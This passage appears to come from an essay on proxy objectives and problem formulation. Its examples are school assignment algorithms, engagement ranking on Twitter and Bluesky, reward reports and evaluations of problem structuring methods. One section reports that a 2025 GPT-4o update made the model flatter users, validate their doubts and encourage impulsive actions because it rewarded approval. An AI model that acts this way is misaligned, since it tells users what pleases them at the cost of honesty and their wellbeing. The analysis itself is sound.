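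Better proxies might have reduced the segregation if practical obstacles caused part of it. Robertson and colleagues could not determine how much these obstacles contributed, because they reached few low-income, Black or Hispanic families.

Several of the signs were visible. In theory, no family could gain by misreporting its preferences, but parents traded strategies online. Some advised visiting the enrolment office repeatedly or staying on waiting lists until ten days into the school year. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood how the algorithm worked.

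The board's finding does not prove that the algorithm caused the increase in segregation, since other things in the city may have changed over those years. The priority rule also did some good. Children with priority enrolled in schools where an average of 45.0% of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 31.6% at their neighbourhood schools. That was still well below the 57.2% average at the schools where children without priority enrolled.

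Parents living near popular schools pressed for a return to neighbourhood assignment, but about three-quarters of the children with priority attended schools outside the priority areas, and many might have lost that option. Another approach would be to give schools in the priority areas more resources so that families had less need to leave, but no assignment algorithm can do that, however well its objective is designed.

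### Engagement ranking on social media

Many social media platforms rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. They treat engagement as evidence that the user wants more of the same. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this assumption on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), which was published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

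In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The table gives the differences between the two timelines in standard deviations:

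| Measure | Engagement timeline compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. But users said they barely preferred the tweets it chose overall, and that they liked its political choices less than tweets picked only for being recent.

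Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets, about 20 per reader. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want more, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by people on the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

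If a platform wants to show people what they value, this evidence suggests that it chose the wrong proxy, though for tweets overall the proxy failed to benefit users rather than harming them. For someone worried about political hostility, the evidence suggests that the platform chose both the wrong proxy and the wrong problem, because even a feed based on people's stated wishes would keep showing them attacks on their opponents. A variant that broke ties against hostile tweets did better by adding an objective that individual users had not asked for. An investor who cares only about time spent could reasonably say that the platform had neither fault.

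The study covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. People may also report more respectable tastes than they have. Later work adds evidence that the proxy fails. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that among 715 X users, posts that conflicted with a person's stated values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that fit those values. In the experiments in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people who could set weights on their own values built feeds that differed substantially from engagement-based feeds.

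A randomised experiment on the platform Bluesky provides stronger evidence about effects over time. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how researchers assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 American election. Compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The third feed reduced the influence of extreme users and constant posters, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

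That result weakens the defence that platforms have to show people toxic posts to keep them happy. It does not show whether a less toxic feed would earn as much from advertising.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

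OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem more simply to too much focus on short-term feedback.

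Before the launch, automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new model, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk, so the testers' impressions were the only warning. The company launched the model based on the trial results and later called this the wrong decision.

The company's account and the press account differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy, according to three employees. It also reports that users in the trial were more likely to come back every day, a measure the company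 had been watching closely.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let more users try models before release, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgment, even when trial results look good. New tests and new weights on the rewards are single-loop changes. The commitment on testers goes further, because good scores would no longer be enough to justify a launch.

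The evidence firmly supports the conclusion that OpenAI used a wrong proxy, because it wanted helpful answers but rewarded approval, which people also give to flattery. Whether the company was also solving the wrong problem depends on why it wants users to return. Its spokesperson told the Times that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, which would make daily return another proxy, though a doubtful one. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already struggling may have used it more.

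The company's next step suggests that it had not settled this question. It went back to a version from March to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, even though Sam Altman, its chief executive, had also described that version as sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not isolate the effect of one update, but they show that withdrawing the update was not enough.

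GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating, and outside psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal isn't necessarily wrong for a company that needs income, but the company could fully meet it while causing a great deal of harm, so it cannot be the whole objective.

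OpenAI has since added evaluations for emotional reliance and signs of psychosis or mania. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). In October, eight states sued, alleging that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that its protections for young people go beyond those of many competitors. If the retention records become public, they may show whether the company treated users' daily return as a sign of usefulness or as the goal itself.

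### Preparing to reopen the question

In San Francisco and at OpenAI, people noticed that something was wrong but had no prior agreement about what should follow. A team can make that agreement before launch, when nobody yet has results to defend:

1. Record the formulation, the alternatives the team rejected, and the assumptions it depends on.
2. For each important assumption, name an observation that would refute it, with a number and a date.
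3. Give a named person the authority to pause the system if that observation occurs. This person's pay or promotion should not depend on the metric.
4. After a pause, examine the system's successes and decide whether to repair the model, replace the proxy or reopen the problem.
5. Write down what changed and why, including any decision to carry on despite the evidence.

Reward reports provide a format for these records. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed them as documents to write before deployment. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues developed them into documents that a team revises while the system runs. They argue that existing formats such as model cards, which describe a model at one point in time, do not record why designers chose an objective or what evidence would challenge their assumptions.

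A reward report has six sections: basic details of the system, the intent behind the objective, the system's connections with institutions and the people affected, technical implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. The section on intent lists performance metrics, which the system optimizes, separately from oversight metrics, which people monitor but the system does not optimize. The maintenance section sets a review schedule, lists the events that trigger an early review, and includes a changelog.

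Part of the broadband company's report might read:

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | Clear up customers' troubles within the monthly spending limit, so that they stay |
| Performance metric | Share of customers who do not ask about the same thing again within 40 days |
| Oversight metrics | Cancellations; share of 200 customers phoned each month who can now read their bill |
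| Main assumption | Customers who get an explanation can read the next bill |
| Update trigger | The performance metric rises by 10 points over three bills, but cancellations do not fall |
| Authority to pause | Head of customer service |
| Next scheduled review | After the third bill |

Gilbert and colleagues apply the format to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in 2022 that was meant to improve through users' feedback. Their questions include which outputs would make the designers take it offline and who could veto its public operation. OpenAI would have benefited from answering both before April 2025. But managers who can overrule testers can also overrule a report, so someone must have actual authority to pause the system.

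### The cost of reopening too readily

A team that reopens the question after every bad month will get little done. Suppose the broadband company watches ten oversight metrics, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a month is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the company would reopen the question needlessly almost five times a year. If it waits until the same metric raises an alarm two months in a row, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

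Waiting for a second alarm lets a real fault do damage for another month. A team should wait if the alarm is about long queues, but act on the first alarm about danger to someone's life.

Triggers also have to be larger than the noise in the measurements. If half of the 200 customers phoned can read their bill, chance could move the result by about seven percentage points in either direction, so a trigger set at two points would often go off when nothing had changed.

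A review can be worth holding even when the system is probably solving the right problem. Suppose a review costs £30,000 and would certainly reveal a wrong problem that would otherwise cost £20,000 a month for a year, or £240,000 in total. The review pays for itself on average if the chance of a wrong problem is more than 30,000/240,000, or one in eight.

These figures don't include the political effects of reopening a question. Everyone who disliked the first answer gets another chance to change it, and those with the most time and influence will use that chance best. San Francisco's decision to drop its algorithm coincided with pressure from families near popular schools, whose preferred replacement could have taken choices away from poorer children. Agreeing in advance on triggers for reopening the question helps, because a group then has to point to evidence rather than just complain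 more loudly. But the people who choose the triggers also have interests, so the groups most at risk should be among them.

The right threshold also depends on how quickly a team can undo its decision. OpenAI restored an older model in about 24 hours, so it could pause first and investigate afterwards. A school district cannot withdraw an assignment system without another way to place its pupils. San Francisco was still using its algorithm in 2021, more than two years after voting to replace it. When a replacement takes that long, officials should begin the review while the evidence is still weak, and keep the old system running until they have something better.

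## How well problem structuring works

The value of a review, or of structuring a problem before anyone builds a system, depends on how often teams solve the wrong problem. Nobody has a good estimate of that rate. Researchers have instead counted failed decisions and failed AI projects, and they have mostly evaluated structuring methods by asking participants what they got out of them.

### How often decisions fail

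The best-known figure comes from the management researcher Paul Nutt, who reports in *Surprising but true* (1999) that half of 356 decisions in medium to large American and Canadian organisations failed. The decisions covered everyday matters such as new products, equipment, pricing and staffing. Nutt interviewed key participants in each decision, including the person responsible, and followed what happened for two years.

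A decision counted as a success if the organisation put it to use and kept using it. A merger succeeded if the companies completed it, and a new information system failed if staff went on using the old one. Interviewers can check this fairly easily, but it doesn't measure whether the organisation was solving the right problem. By this standard, the broadband company's first assistant would have succeeded if it had run for two years, however many customers cancelled, and failed if the company had scrapped it after a month to fix the bill.

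Some of Nutt's cases are clearly errors of the third kind. An Ohio agency had a growing backlog of appeals over social security benefits, so its staff analysed how they handled claims and began processing similar ones together. The backlog kept growing until claims took a year. The director then happened to find a loophole in the law that had accidentally made more people eligible, and the legislature closed it. The staff had been looking for faster ways to process claims without asking why there were so many.

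Nutt also compared the ways managers had set a direction:

| How the manager began | Share of decisions | Still in use after two years | In full use after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ready-made idea | 37% | 56% | 42% |
| By analysing a problem | 26% | 55% | 44% |
| By setting an objective | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| By showing that performance fell short of a norm elsewhere | 7% | 96% | 92% |

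Analysing a problem worked no better than starting with a solution. Nutt thinks managers define problems hastily and then search too narrowly. If they decide the advertising is at fault, everyone looks for better advertising. Listing problems also makes people defensive, because they expect to be blamed.

Problem structuring methods have more in common with the practices that did better in Nutt's data. When managers carried out decisions through task forces of the people concerned, 73% of the decisions were in full use after two years. Developing several options raised the success rate from 56% to 70%.

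But managers chose these tactics themselves, and those with easy decisions and cooperative staff may be more inclined to invite participation. The last row of the table covers only 26 decisions. Nutt also writes that this approach cut the time decisions took by 300%, which is impossible, since a 100% cut would reduce the time to zero.

Nutt's later book, *Why Decisions Fail*, suggests that the true failure rate may be higher than half, because organisations tend to cover up failures that escape publicity. Even if that is right, we still wouldn't know how many of those failures began with the wrong problem.

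### Why AI projects fail

RAND's 2024 report *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* drew on interviews with data scientists and engineers from industry and academia. *AI Apocalypse*, an article about the report, puts the number of interviewees at 65 and quotes RAND as saying that misunderstandings about a project's intent and purpose are "the most common reasons for AI project failure".

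IP Carrier (2024) repeats one of RAND's examples, in which business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price when they really need the price with the greatest profit margin. Even the corrected request could go wrong. Say the product costs £6 to make:

| Price | Items sold | Margin per item | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | 1,000 | £2 | £2,000 |
| £12 | 500 | £6 | £3,000 |
| £20 | 50 | £14 | £700 |

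A developer who took "greatest profit margin" literally would choose £20 and earn the least money, so someone still has to ask why the leaders want a high margin.

The report is better known for stating that, by some estimates, more than 80% of AI projects fail, a figure that did not come from the interviews. Addressing the wrong problem can be the most common cause of failure and still account for a minority of failures, so the two claims together do not show that most AI projects fail for that reason.

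Interviews about failure probably exaggerate this cause. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that most of RAND's interviewees were engineers without management roles, which may have skewed the results towards blaming leaders. An engineer whose model nobody used has good reason to say that managers asked for the wrong thing, while the managers might say that the engineer didn't listen.

Hindsight makes this worse, because almost every project begins with some vagueness about its purpose, and after a failure that vagueness looks like the cause. Suppose 80 of 100 projects fail, and the brief was unclear in 60 of the failures and 15 of the 20 successes. Unclear briefs were equally common in both groups, at 75%, but an interviewer who asks only about failures will not find this out. Nutt's study is stronger in this respect because it compared decisions that lasted with decisions that did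 not.

These studies also err in the other direction because, as Kimball noticed, nobody counts the wrong problems that go undiscovered. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than any of them suggests.

### What evaluations of the methods have measured

The most thoroughly reviewed structuring method is group model building, in which clients help to build a system dynamics model of their own problem. Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, in *Group Model Building*, collected 81 published cases, most of them from real organisations, and recorded what each one reported:

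| Outcome | Cases reporting it | Cases reporting its absence | Cases that don't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight into the problem | 67 | 4 | 10 |
| Consensus | 37 | 3 | 41 |
| Changes in the organisation | 33 | 3 | 45 |
| Better communication | 31 | 1 | 49 |
| Commitment to the results | 27 | 3 | 51 |
| Positive reaction from participants | 21 | 0 | 60 |

(The figure for consensus may be too high, because the paper's breakdown by type of study adds up to only 27.)

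Reports that problem structuring succeeded greatly outnumber reports that it failed, but the people reporting were rarely neutral. In more than three-quarters of the cases, the claims of success rested largely on what clients said individually or in group discussions. Consultants and clients can both avoid embarrassment by playing down a bad result. Rouwette and colleagues were also concerned that so few of the published cases were negative.

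Only two of the studies measured insight and agreement objectively. Both found that participants understood the problem better after problem structuring. One found no significant increase in agreement about how the system worked. The other found more agreement about goals, but not significantly more about how to reach them. People who report a consensus may therefore agree less than they think.

The later version of the review, *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), covered 107 cases but found that researchers had reported and assessed them in very different ways. The evidence has improved since then. In *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building* (2016), Scott, Cavana and Cameron counted at least 45 quantitative studies, including controlled experiments. They found some evidence that group model building supports communication and consensus better than traditional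 facilitation, but nobody had compared it with other problem structuring methods. They also called for more objective measures to supplement surveys.

One comparison with ordinary facilitation involved two teams in Las Vegas that worked on urban growth over the same two years. Only one team used group model building. *Group Model Building Wins* (Dwyer and Stave, 2008) calls the result clear evidence of the method's value. But with one team per method, differences in the members or the facilitator could explain the result just as well.

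### Agreement on the wrong problem

A group could achieve all of these outcomes and still solve the wrong problem. The broadband directors could enjoy a workshop, learn how the support queue works, agree that contacts take too long and commit to shortening them. An evaluator would record a positive reaction, insight, consensus and commitment. Satisfaction and agreement are poor evidence that a group has chosen the right problem, since in the experiments on structured conflict, groups working towards consensus were more satisfied but produced worse recommendations.

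Rouwette and colleagues reviewed a project in Door County, Wisconsin, and cite its researcher, Sancar, as someone who borrowed elements of soft systems methodology (SSM). Participants reacted well, gained insight, reached consensus and felt committed to the results. They generally agreed that their diagrams implied solutions. But the managers, who had not helped to build the model, did not act on it because it left out aspects they considered relevant. The participants' questionnaires did not reveal this objection. The managers may have been protecting their own view of the problem, or the participants may have drawn its boundary in the wrong place.

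A project at Shell that also used elements of SSM went better. Its report describes further use of the method, changes in the organisation and good results from those changes. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, although nobody can tell what Shell's managers would have done without the method.

Herrera and colleagues (2016) found that a combination of methods changed participants' thinking more than group model building alone. But people can change their minds for the worse, so to judge whether a method works, a researcher also needs to know whether the new view of the problem is better than the old one.

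A few studies come closer to SSM or to the quality of a formulation:

- Lami and Tavella (2019), in *On the usefulness of soft OR models in decision making*, compared three workshops of master's students. One used SSM, one used the strategic choice approach and one organised itself. The usefulness of the approaches varied, but the researchers judged it by questionnaires and discussions with the students.
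- *The Fact-Net Model* is explicitly about type III errors. Its authors applied their own diagnosis procedure and two others to one real operational problem and compared them. A single problem can show how three procedures differ, but not which one makes fewer errors, and the authors had designed one of the three.
- Harwood (2022), in *Complex Problems and Dealing with them on a Research Methods Course*, built the principles of a structuring method called VIPLAN into a postgraduate course. Over five years of marks and dissertation topics, students seemed to get better at establishing a research question. This is close to the right outcome, but the comparison was between different years' students, and a good research question is one that an examiner approves of rather than one that serves people affected by a decision.

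How widely people use these methods is less informative about how well they work, because managers may also adopt a method because its workshops are pleasant and consultants sell them. *The application of problem structuring methods as a response to problem complexity* (2025) reports that use has increased, and *Dealing with complexity* reports that the methods are well established in Europe but less accepted in the United States.

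The best-controlled evidence concerns single steps, such as warning people that their list of objectives is incomplete, which makes them add more. A whole method combines many such steps with a facilitator and two days away from other work, and evaluations rarely separate the effects of each.

### Is soft systems methodology anything new?

Some operations researchers object that soft systems methodology (SSM) took credit for what good analysts had always done. In *Soft Systems Methodology* (2005), Reisman and Oral argue that SSM's supporters wrongly present hard and soft systems thinking as mutually exclusive. In their view, good analysts move back and forth between the two, needing soft thinking mainly to find the right problem and hard thinking mainly to solve it.

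Reisman and Oral cite historical evidence. In a 1957 textbook, Ackoff and his co-authors told analysts to identify everyone affected by a decision and find out what they wanted. Reisman warned in his own 1979 book that a client's first statement of needs can change greatly after some analysis. Reisman and Oral list nearly 100 publications on such issues from 1953 to 1997, and complain that Checkland and Jim Scholes acknowledged only two of them in a book looking back on 30 years of SSM.

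Reisman and Oral accept that academic operations research lost touch with practice as it became more theoretical. An editor at a leading journal once rejected Reisman's paper on barter because it did not use game theory. They concede that some reaction to such attitudes was needed, and that soft systems methodology (SSM) has the greater role in identifying the right problem.

Reisman and Oral's history is convincing about who had the idea first, but less so about practice, because a textbook can recommend talking to everyone affected even if most of its readers never do it. The National Coal Board's analysts did find that few of their own tasks had begun with a clear requirement, which suggests that some practitioners did a lot of problem structuring without having a name for it. To show that the older approach succeeded, Reisman and Oral list their own studies that clients implemented. Supporters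 of soft systems methodology (SSM) rely on the same kind of evidence, which is weak in both cases because clients also implement solutions to the wrong problem.

Checkland's own work accepts hard methods where the objective is well defined, so a defender of soft systems methodology (SSM) can use it to answer the charge of exclusivity. For Checkland and Scholes, soft thinking differs from hard thinking in treating the inquiry itself as the "system". An analyst could consult every stakeholder and still assume that there is one system in the world with one purpose. Reisman and Oral reply that a process of inquiry is also a system in the classical sense. That may be true, but an analyst would still have to decide whether to model one purpose or several.

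Neither side can show from its projects that its approach prevents errors of the third kind. A practitioner might say this is unavoidable because each intervention happens once. The company that used SSM cannot repeat the same decision without it, and another company would have different people and a different history. Supporters can also blame a project's failure on how the analysts applied the method, while sceptics can say that sensible managers would have succeeded without it.

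Rouwette and colleagues discuss a version of this argument from the evaluation researchers Pawson and Tilley, who say that the same intervention can have different results in subtly different circumstances, so researchers should ask where and for whom it works. Pawson and Tilley explicitly deny that this excuses anyone from using control groups. The argument rules out a control group for one company's project, but not a trial that randomly assigns many teams to use a method or not, because differences between companies would tend to even out.

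### Recent work with AI

Researchers have begun to apply problem structuring to AI projects and to use language models as assistants. The programme for *Impact of AI on Soft OR* (2025), a EURO conference session for operations researchers, included talks on generative AI and on a chatbot for finding out what organisations need.

Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, analysed 774 AI cases to find factors that make a project risky. They turned these factors into seven matrices that a team can use to spot a poor idea before development starts, and demonstrated them in case studies. The case studies show how a team would use the matrices, but not whether teams that use them choose better projects.

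In a controlled experiment for a master's thesis, Sirch (2026) tested how three prompts affect a language model's problem structuring: a plain prompt, one that gave instructions, and one that broke the task into parts. This can help a manager write a better prompt. To find out whether the manager then solves the right problem, someone would have to track what happened after the decision and ask the people it affected.

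No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether problem structuring, with or without a language model, leads AI teams to solve the wrong problem less often. One may exist, since the relevant work is scattered across several fields, but it is not usually cited as evidence for these methods.

### A trial that would measure the right thing

A randomised trial of problem structuring is feasible. Researchers could collect 50 briefs for AI projects that organisations have not yet started, and give each brief to two teams of four. One team, chosen by coin flip, would spend two days structuring the problem, and the other would spend two days exploring the data and building models. Both teams need equal time because a team might improve its formulation simply by thinking about the brief for longer.

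1. The structuring team sets out rival views of the situation, looks for missing objectives and writes at least two formulations before choosing one. Several facilitators should take part across the trial, so that the result does not depend on one person's skill.
2. Both teams submit a page stating the objective, the options, the constraints and the boundary. Either team may recommend against building an AI system.
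3. A writer who does not know which team is which puts both pages into the same format and adds a plain description of what would happen if the system achieved a perfect score.
4. Ten people whom the project would affect read both versions. They say which they would prefer, and whether either would leave their main concern unmet.

The researchers should recruit the judges themselves, since an organisation might leave out the same people it left out of its brief. None of the judges should have helped the structuring team, or they would be judging their own ideas. At the end, the judges should guess which page came from that team. If they are right much more than half the time, the writer has not hidden the difference.

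For the broadband company, one page might propose answering customers within three minutes and the other sending bills they can read. The judges would include customers, support agents, billing staff and people who had cancelled. These groups might disagree, so the researchers should report each group's answers as well as the overall preference. The researchers should also count one result per brief, because ten opinions about the same two pages are not ten independent tests of structuring.

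If structuring produces the preferred formulation for 70% of briefs, a trial with 50 briefs has nearly an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. With 13 briefs, the chance is about 20%. *Is Group Model Building worthwhile* describes a controlled study with 26 groups, half of which used group model building, so researchers have already organised a trial of the smaller size. The larger trial would take 100 teams and 800 working days, which is a lot for a university department but not for a group of companies that each run dozens of AI projects.

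The share of formulations that would leave people's concerns unmet, even if the AI system scored perfectly, matters more than which formulations judges prefer, because judges may be choosing the better of two bad ones. If structuring cut that share from 40% to 35%, it would prevent one wrong formulation for every 20 teams that used it. A company could then compare the cost of 20 workshops with the cost of one failed project.

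The judges would also be predicting how they would feel, and Boston's parents showed how much opinions can change when a plan becomes specific. The researchers should therefore ask the same people again a year later about the projects that went ahead. Ideally, a second coin flip would decide which of the two formulations each organisation tries first, since managers given the choice might build only the one they already preferred.
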